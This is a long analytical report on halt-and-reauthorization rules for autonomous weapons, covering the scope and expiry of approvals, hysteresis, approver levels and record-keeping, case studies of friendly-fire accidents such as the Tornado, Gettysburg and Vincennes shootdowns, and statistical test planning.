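| Measure | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad requests that operators refuse | Refusals decline late in a shift or after a run of false halts | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| Planted good requests that operators refuse | An operator does well on bad requests by refusing nearly everything | Some of the "good" cases may be doubtful |
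| Evidence opened before approval | An operator approves before a video has finished | Opening a video does not prove that anyone watched it |
| Time taken, by type of trigger | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Experienced operators may be quick and accurate |
| First judgments changed after the label appears | An operator nearly always gives in to the software | The software may have been right |
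| Fresh review of a random sample of approvals | Reviewers would have refused many of them | Reviewers have more time and may know what happened next |
| Treatment of operators who refuse | They lose assignments or receive worse reports | There may be too few refusals to compare |

Records of how long operators take to approve are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to fake, because an operator can wait 30 seconds and press the button without properly reviewing the case. Results from planted test cases are harder to fake, provided that operators cannot recognise the tests.

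Inspectors would need to plant dozens of bad requests to measure how often an operator misses one. If an operator correctly refuses 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it is below 5 percent, the operator would have to refuse 59 out of 59. Waiting for genuine problems would take much longer. If 1.9 percent of halts involve real anomalies, the rate given earlier, an operator would have to handle about 1,600 halts to encounter 30 of them, and the inspector would still have to work out afterwards which halts those were.

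## Restoring permission after an approval

Designers have to decide beforehand which attacks an operator's approval permits and for how long, because a "yes" alone doesn't specify either. They also have to make sure that the facts on which the operator based the approval are still true when the weapon attacks, which may be minutes later.

### How much an approval should cover

The loitering munition's operator could approve four different things.

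| Approval | What the munition may do | When it ends | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | Dive once at one tank | After that dive, even an aborted one | The tank escapes while the munition asks again |
| One target | Attack that tank, with repeated attempts | When the munition loses track of the tank | People arrive between attempts |
| Rest of the mission | Attack any armoured vehicle in the 5 km box, as before the halt | At minute 30 | The operator has examined only one scene |
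| Changed envelope | Attack within new limits, such as a different box | At a new time limit | Nobody has checked the new area for civilians |

Soldiers who direct air strikes near friendly troops already make similar choices. Under Type 1 control, the most restrictive form in a Marine Corps Training Command text, the controller must see the target and check the aircraft's line of attack before clearing it to drop. Type 2 also covers one attack at a time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch*, controllers in Iraq often used Type 3, which cleared aircraft to drop within a certain area for a specified period.

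Michael Carey prefers the wider kind of approval. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that jamming and the pace of attacks in Ukraine have made approving each attack unworkable as the main safeguard. He proposes that commanders instead rate each part of the map for risk and set how much autonomy a weapon may have there, and until when. If the time runs out or the weapon crosses a boundary, the weapon drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. This gives the commander more time to judge, but a halt often means that something on the map has changed.

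A reasonable principle is that an approval should cover only the question the operator answered. If two position estimates disagreed and the operator has established where the munition is, the original clearance applies again and the munition can resume its mission. If the question was about someone standing beside a tank, the approval covers only that tank. If a formation has scattered, the commander needs to issue a new order.

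The triggers should stay active after an approval. But suppose the operator decides that the person beside the tank is one of its crew. That person is still within 50 metres, so the same trigger would immediately halt the attack again. The software should therefore ignore that person, but halt again if a second person appears. If it cannot tell the two apart, the operator has to watch the dive.

### When an approval should expire

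An approval becomes less reliable as its evidence ages. An older edition of *JP 3-09.3*, the US manual for close air support, warns that forces move so fast in the desert that a location occupied by an enemy unit when it is nominated as a target could easily be occupied by a friendly one soon afterwards.

Designers can estimate how long the evidence stays reliable. Suppose an image shows nobody within 150 metres of a tank, and the munition must not attack if anyone is within 50 metres. Someone running at 5 metres a second could cover the 100 metres between in 20 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h could cover it in about seven.

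The clock should start when the camera takes the picture, because the operator also takes time to answer. With the 108-second answer assumed earlier, the picture would be far too old by the time the munition received the approval. The operator could instead provisionally approve an attack on the tank, then confirm it from a new picture just before the munition dives. Without a link to send that picture, the munition has only its own sensors to detect new arrivals. Relying on those sensors may be acceptable for a tank in empty desert, but not for one in a town.

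### Why permission should return slowly

Oktenli's rule in the Modern War Institute article is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon that has lost a permission should regain it only after sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

A brief good signal is weak evidence of recovery. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that a satellite receiver is still giving false positions, and that a working receiver passes a consistency check 99 percent of the time, while one giving false positions passes 30 percent of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the receiver is working by 0.99/0.30 = 3.3, so the odds are still about 6 to 1 that it is wrong. Five independent passes multiply them by about 390, which leaves roughly a 5 percent chance that the receiver is still giving false positions.

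Real checks a second apart are seldom independent, so five passes prove less than they would if the checks were independent. An enemy who can fake one good reading can probably fake five. Oktenli worries that if a single good sample restored full permission, an enemy could interfere on and off to influence when the weapon was free to attack.

Even without enemy action, small random changes can also repeatedly remove and restore permission if the evidence hovers around a single threshold. Oktenli calls this permission flapping. Where a human must approve each restoration, flapping would instead produce a stream of requests, each of which might be out of date before the operator read it.

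### Hysteresis

Engineers prevent this kind of flicker with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and switching on. A thermostat does this so that a heater doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

Suppose the munition halts as soon as its two position estimates differ by more than 200 metres, without the two-second delay assumed earlier. With hysteresis, it becomes eligible for restoration only after the gap has stayed below 100 metres for 30 seconds. The table assumes that the gap holds steady between readings.

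| Seconds | Gap (m) | One threshold at 200 m | Two thresholds and 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | May attack | May attack |
| 10 | 210 | Halted | Halted |
| 20 | 190 | May attack | Halted |
| 30 | 220 | Halted | Halted |
| 40 | 195 | May attack | Halted |
| 50 | 90 | May attack | Halted, timer starts |
| 60 | 120 | May attack | Halted, timer resets |
| 70 | 80 | May attack | Halted, timer starts |
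| 80 | 70 | May attack | Halted |
| 90 | 60 | May attack | Halted |
| 100 | 50 | May attack | Eligible for restoration |

The single threshold halts the munition twice and lets it attack at 20 seconds, when the positions still differ by 190 metres. With hysteresis, the munition halts once, and an approval can restore the mission from 100 seconds onward.

Robot designers have used both parts of this remedy. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a delivery robot on the Simplex design, with a verified backup controller. Control returns to the main controller only if its next move is safe and a minimum time has passed:

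return control if *x*′ is in the safe region and *t* ≥ *t*_switch + *T*_min

Here *x*′ is the state the robot would reach next, *t*_switch is the time the backup took over, and *T*_min is the minimum time.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues dropped the fixed wait in a later version, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The backup now returns control once *V*(*x*) ≤ α*c*, where *V* grows with the square of the robot's distance from its ideal state, *c* marks the edge of a region in which they have proved the robot stable, and α is a fraction. If α were 0.25, the robot would have to be no more than half as far from its ideal state as the edge is. They argue that the proof makes a minimum time unnecessary. A weapon still needs the wait because nobody has a comparable proof that its software has identified a target correctly.

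Hysteresis also has drawbacks. An enemy could keep resetting the munition's timer by transmitting false signals for just one second in every 30. Designers could require 55 good readings in the last 60 instead of an unbroken run, but the munition could then recover despite five bad readings a minute. Motion sensors also drift, so after ten minutes of circling, their position estimate might differ from the satellite estimate by more than 100 metres even if the satellite signals were genuine again. The munition would then never become eligible.

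A human can solve both problems with independent evidence, for example by matching a river bend in the image to a map and correcting the munition's position. But while the signals remain doubtful, the operator should be able to approve only one target at a time. The rest of the mission should wait for the full 30 seconds of agreement.

Thirty seconds would be far too long for the ship's gun, which has at most 47 seconds to stop a missile. Oktenli does not want one recovery time for every weapon and expects a defensive system under mass attack to need a different rule from a munition near civilians. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a general form for such rules, a "runtime assurance contract" that states in advance how new evidence may change what a system is permitted to do. Under such a contract, the gun might regain permission after a sailor's approval and half a second of steady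 radar data, but it should still halt without delay.

### Binding an approval to its evidence

Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it: the sensor picture, the target's track, the navigation estimate, the software version and the rules in force. If any of these changes before the attack, the approval should no longer apply.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) shows how software can enforce this. Each time a trading program's permissions change, they get a new number. Suppose the program approves an order under number 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then lowers its trading limit, and the number becomes 42. A check just before the trade rejects the old order because its number no longer matches. Shajari's prototype rejected such orders in tests with a simulated broker. The check fails if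 the system hasn't detected the change, or if an order can reach the market by another route.

In *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, Fernandez (2026) goes further and proposes that software work out its authority again before every action. The paper also separates "deny", when the facts show that an action is not allowed, from "halt", when a necessary fact is missing. This distinction is useful for weapons. A clearer signal should not reopen the question after the operator has identified a target as a tractor, but a later image might reopen it if smoke had hidden the target. Unlike Fernandez's software, which resumes by itself once the missing fact arrives, a halted weapon would still need a person's approval.

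Taken literally, binding an approval to one camera frame would cancel it within a fraction of a second. Designers have to decide which changes matter and how large they must be. For the munition, they might choose these:

| Change after the approval | What it cancels |
|---|---|
| The munition loses sight of the tank for more than two seconds | Approval of that tank |
| Another person comes within 50 metres | Approval of that tank |
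| The position estimates disagree again | All approvals |
| Someone installs new software or a new recognition model | All approvals |
| The commander changes the box, the time limit or the permitted targets | All approvals |
| The battery drains at the expected rate | Nothing |

At 30 km/h, a tank moves about 17 metres in two seconds. On open ground the munition would probably find the same vehicle again, but in a column of similar vehicles it might pick the wrong one, so the time limit should be shorter there.

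The last check should come at the latest point when the munition can still pull out of its dive. In the ten-second dive assumed earlier, that point is eight seconds in. A check made only at the start of the dive would miss anything that happened in those eight seconds.

### Who may approve

The approver should be someone who can find out whether the problem is gone. A crew member can usually tell that a radio link is working again, but can't judge from one screen why a recognition model classified a tractor as a tank.

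| Reason for the halt | Lowest suitable approver | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link, now restored | The operator | That munition |
| Person near the target | The operator, with a second reviewer if in doubt | That tank |
| Scattered formation, or a need to search a new area | The commander who gave the original clearance | The new mission |
| Suspected software fault | A senior commander, on engineers' advice | Every weapon with that software |

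The trigger should automatically determine the level of approval required. Otherwise a crew in a hurry could treat a software fault as a passing glitch and give the approval themselves. Crew members should be free to refer a decision to a higher level but not a lower one.

Naming the approver also settles who is responsible. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a US House bill would make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending such uses of force. Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, think a person whose intervention causes an unlawful or worse result should answer for it, unless the circumstances justified the decision. That seems fair only if the display showed the operator what they needed to know. If it left out the software fault, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the display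 or sent the request to the wrong level.

### Lifting a fleet-wide stop

If one munition attacks a tractor because of a software fault, every munition running the same software version may do the same. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the Department of Defense directive includes, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but they don't set out how to return those systems to service.

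Aviation has more experience with restoring permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The agency lifted the order 20 months later. The new software compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Before each aircraft could return to service, its airline still had to install the changes, test the sensors and make a check flight, and pilots needed new training.

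The US military accepted more uncertainty with the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft it grounded in December 2023 after a crash killed eight people. It allowed flights again in March 2024. Officials knew which part had failed but not fully why, so they added maintenance checks and kept the aircraft within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield.

An army could combine the two approaches. Engineers would first replay the recorded data from the mistaken attack and confirm that they could reproduce the error. They would then correct the software, or go back to an older version if it handled the same data properly. A substantial change might also require a new senior review. The army would check that each weapon had the right version, and the first weapons to return to service could attack only in open country, with approval for every target.

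A few successful flights would not prove much. If the fault affects one attack in 20, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 attacks in a row will go well, and about a 5 percent chance that 60 will. Replaying thousands of recorded scenes would be a better test, although it can't reveal a fault that depends on something nobody recorded.

A stop order may not reach weapons that are already flying without a link. Time limits are important for these weapons because a munition cleared for 30 minutes can't keep operating with the fault after that. Ships present a harder problem because stopping all of a fleet's guns would leave it defenceless against missiles. Crews could instead approve every shot until the engineers had finished, accepting that the fastest missiles might get through.

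### What the record must contain

Investigators need to reconstruct what the weapon detected, what the human saw and what the approval allowed. For each halt, the record should contain:

- the trigger, the reading that set it off, the threshold and the time
- the images and messages the operator received, and which ones they opened
- the operator's first judgment, final answer and name, including any refusal or failure to answer
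- the scope and expiry of the approval
- the versions of the software, recognition model, map and orders
- every later change in permission, with its cause
- what the weapon attacked, and what investigators later found there

Fernandez allows busy systems to keep only a sample of their routine records, but requires them to log every halt and every change between acting and halting. Carey proposes recording an author, a timestamp and an expiry for each map boundary. Investigators could then examine whether the commander had classified the area correctly, as well as whether the weapon had followed that classification.

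The loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to send its record before impact. A two-kilobyte summary takes less than 0.02 seconds to send over the one-megabit link assumed earlier, and the control station can store the images it has already received. If jamming cuts the link during the dive, the record of the final seconds is lost, including any trigger that fired too late for the munition to pull out.

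## Whether a halt would have prevented past accidents

Armed forces have investigated several attacks on the wrong people in enough detail to test a halt and re-authorization rule against them. For each case, the test is whether the weapon could have detected that something was wrong, whether there was time to ask a person, whether that person had better information than the weapon, and whether a refusal would have prevented the harm.

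| Case | Detectable anomaly? | Time to ask? | Better human information? | Would refusal have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | Yes, in the battery's equipment but not in the target's flight | About a minute, or longer if the equipment faults had caused the halt | Not in the battery, possibly at headquarters | Yes |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes, failing identification and data links | Hours, for the equipment faults | Probably, elsewhere in the strike group | Yes |
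| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Perhaps only after launch | Probably very little | No | Yes |
| US Army Rangers, 2009 | No | Unclear | No machine was involved | Yes |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, the crew's reports contradicted the radar | Under a minute for the captain | No, the ship's data were better | Yes |
| South African gun, 2007 | Yes, the barrel left its arc | None once it moved | No | Only a refusal to resume after the repair |

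Unlike the loitering munition, none of these weapons was searching for targets unsupervised. In five cases a person approved the attack or gave the order that set it off, and the sixth was a mechanical failure. The cases are therefore better evidence about the human's part in the rule than about the machine's. Refusing would prevent almost any mistaken attack, so the last column matters less than whether anything would have led someone to refuse.

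### Faults in the weapon's own equipment

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have.

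The Tornado also did not answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Patriot's software treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

A detector for unfamiliar targets would probably not have halted this attack, since the Tornado matched the computer's description of a missile. The battery's condition was a better warning. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

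Software could easily have checked for both faults before the Tornado appeared. If either fault had triggered a halt, someone would have had time to find the codes or arrange for headquarters to confirm targets. Once the jet was on the screen, the crew had about one minute. Even an unanswered request for re-authorization might have saved the Tornado, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

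The crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military account of the American investigation. To prevent the accident, the rules themselves would therefore have had to treat missing equipment as a reason to hold fire.

In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards on autonomous weapons could expose American and allied troops to friendly fire, and that adversaries might deliberately cause such incidents. The letter mentions no past incident, but the Navy has published a detailed investigation of a recent one.

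In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

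The Gettysburg's IFF system and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed intermittently during the deployment. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that someone had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

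This accident is the strongest case for the rule. A trigger for failed IFF could have halted the missiles hours earlier and shown the crew why. The crew could then have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

A cruiser that halted whenever its IFF failed might have been unable to defend the carrier when it was most needed, and its crew would have had a strong reason to disable the trigger for the halt. The faults had lasted for weeks. By Seck's account, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and they were firing drones and missiles at the strike group on the night of the accident.

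A narrower trigger could apply only to objects approaching along the return routes of friendly aircraft. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended safe return corridors. An enemy who learned where a corridor was could send a missile along it, so the corridor would have to be narrow and change often.

The Gettysburg case also suggests that a halt should spread automatically after a report of friendly fire. Seck reports that the officer supervising the strike group's defences gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The two launches came about a minute apart, so a software halt could have kept the second jet from being targeted only if someone had recognised the mistake and the halt had taken effect within that minute.

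### A false missile and a platoon whose evidence agreed

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders introduced something close to a halt rule. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

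On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

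The Army had a halt that a human could lift, but the same command both prepared the launcher and permitted it to fire. Separate commands would have prevented the accidental approval. They might not have saved White, the jet's pilot, because the officer would still have had to decide whether to attack what looked like a real missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified the jet. Asking the second to confirm the first's track might only have repeated the error.

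A check after launch might have done more. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. By contrast, US Central Command's published summary of its investigation said that soldiers had violated launch procedures but did not explain how.

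The interceptor could also have had its own trigger. A fighter jet and a falling ballistic missile move very differently, so software might have detected that the object the seeker found did not match the track the crew had fired at. With seconds left, the interceptor could not have waited for a human to respond, so it would have had to turn away or destroy itself.

In the 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, even a person looking for a contradiction in the evidence would have found none. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, had radio intercepts indicating that the enemy was close. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

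No autonomous weapon was involved, but the same evidence would have given a machine no reason to halt. A second approver with the same reports would probably have agreed with Ramos. Ramos thinks that software combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. The software would have needed information he didn't have, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier.

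Ramos concludes that humans must keep the decision to kill in ground combat, but that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. The other cases are a reason to doubt the claim about air and sea. Four of the six happened in those settings, and Hawley describes the lower airspace that Patriot defends as cluttered and ambiguous. Open water makes recognition easier only if friendly and civilian aircraft are absent or can reliably identify themselves.

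### Accurate data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had accurately tracked the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces the F-14 label to a single military IFF signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport the airliner had left. The ship never received that signal again. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which was running late. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this oversight partly to the dark control room and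 a change of time zone.

The crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats. A gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another that loose objects flew across the control room. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but it remained labeled as a fighter.

Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. He had received permission to attack at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He approved the attack at about nine miles, after hearing that the aircraft was descending and accelerating.

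In effect, Rogers halted the attack and then re-authorized it on less accurate information than his ship's computer had. He would probably have given the same answer if asked again. A second opinion from his control room might not have helped either, since three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. People on another American ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Their opinion would have been more useful if it had reached Rogers in time.

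The best trigger would have compared the crew's claims with the ship's data. If an operator had entered "descending" while the radar measured a climb, the software could have halted the launch and shown Rogers the aircraft's last ten altitudes. It could not have checked claims made only by voice over the ship's internal circuit. The large screen in front of Rogers did not display altitude, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking for a way to show on it whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

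Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had not answered repeated warnings. He also gave little weight to the aircraft's position in a civilian air corridor, since such corridors covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might fly in one.

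If Crowe was right, even with a perfect display Rogers would have had an unidentified aircraft, a threatened ship and a few seconds to choose. The halt would then have helped only if the Navy had already made holding fire the default near civilian air routes.

### A gun too fast for a human answer

An accident in South Africa is often cited as an example of a robot weapon running out of control. On 12 October 2007, during an army exercise at Lohatla, an anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), the first press account, described a computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

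Defence minister Lekota (2007) gave a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. He said the crew had set the gun to manual and clamped its barrels in position. The gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When firing resumed, it swung to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Eight guns stood in a row 20 metres apart, so the burst hit the crews of the guns beside it.

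A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the system that turns the gun. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault.

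No person could have answered a re-authorization request in time once the gun began to swing. Published accounts of the burst's length range from an eighth of a second to two seconds. An automatic cut-off like the verified monitor on the ship's gun could have blocked firing as soon as the barrel left its permitted arc. The gun in this accident had computerised boundaries, but only in its electric mode. An outside expert whom Engelbrecht quotes also suspected that the crew had not fitted end-stops, which are mechanical blocks that limit how far the gun can turn.

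A human decision would have been useful earlier, after the repair. If the repair had triggered a halt, an inspector could have checked the turning mechanism before the gun fired again. That would have prevented the accident only if the inspector had known to look for a sheared pin, which was less likely because the manufacturer had not disclosed the foreign failure. A report of that failure could have halted all 48 guns.

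### Accidents avoided and missiles stopped

First reports can make such cases look simpler than they were. In 1988 Crowe initially said that Flight 655 was diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found it was climbing inside the corridor. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed in the Middle East after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*. The four questions can't be answered for this crash until it is investigated, since the military had not said whether the other aircraft shot the F-16 down, according to Political Wire's *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet ‘Incorrectly Targeted’ by Own Side* (2026).

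The six accidents also do not show how often people stop mistakes. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Events like these seldom lead to a public inquiry, so a sample of shootdowns makes human judgment look worse than it is. The sample could equally omit cases in which a person overruled a machine that was right.

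Past accidents don't show how many real attacks a halt would let through. In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A rule that led people to refuse all 11 engagements would have saved those three, but it would have increased total deaths if the nine missiles had together killed more than three people.

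A good rule would not have halted all 11. Estimating how many it would have halted requires knowing which batteries had missing codes or broken links when they fired. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not include this, and its full report is classified. The summary does show that errors were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the radars perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. With that many chances, even a one-in-a-million error rate could produce a few shootdowns.

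After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft in the Persian Gulf, and the aircraft hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Vincennes was operating under those rules when it shot down Flight 655.

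## Testing the rule before the weapon is fielded

Most of the weapons in those accidents had no automatic halt, so the records can't show how reliably one would work. An army would have to find out by testing, and it would need evidence of four things:

- The weapon halts when it should.
- It seldom halts when nothing relevant is wrong.
- It behaves safely while it waits.
- A real operator gives a considered answer.

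Testers have to measure missed and needless halts together, because a munition that halted before every attack would never miss one.

### How many trials without a miss

Suppose the munition misses a fraction *p* of the halts it should make. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the largest *p* that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5 percent:

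(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a munition misses no halts in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 halt in 1,000. Only trials in which the munition should halt count. Doctors use the same calculation, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

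A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need some 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. A munition that misses an average of 1 halt in 3,000 is three times better than the requirement, but it still has a 63 percent chance of failing a 3,000-trial test that allows no misses.

If a munition fails, the army should not repeat the test until it passes. A munition that misses exactly 1 halt in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five. If the software hasn't changed, the testers should combine the trials from all the tests.

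### Why 3,000 trials may prove less than they seem to

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as very accurate for large *n*, provided that the trials are independent. Trials of a weapon often aren't. If testers run each of 60 scenes 50 times, they have 3,000 trials but only 60 different situations. A standard correction for this is:

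effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scene, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scene, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 trials give as much information as about 500 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 60, and the bound is 5 percent.

Varying the conditions helps, but testers can't try every combination. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and other factors could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers can still cover every pair of settings. For ten conditions with four settings each, that takes a few dozen well-chosen trials, compared with over a million to cover every combination. Those trials would expose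 a fault that appears whenever smoke coincides with a low sun, but might miss one that also requires snow.

The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of anomaly that weren't tested. Suppose the munition misses 1 in 1,000 anomalies of the kinds tested and half of all others. If one real anomaly in ten is of an untested kind, the overall miss rate is about 5 percent, fifty times the rate in the tests.

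### What simulation adds

Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable and lets testers put simulated children beside a simulated tank. The guidebook describes software that searches for weaknesses by automatically varying the conditions and concentrating on those where a small change alters the result sharply. It might find, for example, that the munition starts missing people when the sun is directly behind them. Testers could then fly a real munition in that light. They would still need a separate random sample for the 3/*n* calculation, because trials chosen for their difficulty don't give the miss rate in ordinary use.

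A simulation may also be wrong about the sensors. The radar network that Rainey and colleagues tested was nearly 30 percentage points less accurate on real images than on noise-free simulated ones. Sixty live flights without a miss would put the live miss rate below about 5 percent. That is too few flights to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000, but enough to expose an error as large as the radar network's. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each program doesn't have to build its own.

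### A test plan

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | Freeze the camera image, reset the flight computer, or cut the link during an approval | The munition keeps permission to attack, or its fallback doesn't start |
| Degraded sensing | Use smoke, decoys, jamming and false satellite signals, both steadily and in pulses | The halt comes late, or permission returns during a brief clean signal |
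| Unfamiliar scenes | Let outsiders choose scenes after the developers have finished the software | The munition attacks something it should have referred to a person |
| Simultaneous halts | Halt 30 munitions with one disturbance | A munition resumes without an approval that covers it |
| Unannounced problems | Hide bad requests among hundreds of proper ones | The operator approves a bad request |

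Testers should also combine faults, since jamming can cut the link and corrupt the position data at the same time. They should inject faults into the fallback and the monitor too, for example by recreating the computer failure behind the 2016 Predator crash.

The unfamiliar scenes should be chosen by people who did not work on the weapon, because its designers will tend to test the problems they have already solved. Farmers, medics or soldiers who have fought in similar terrain might suggest a tractor under a tarpaulin, a funeral procession or a tank crew carrying a wounded man.

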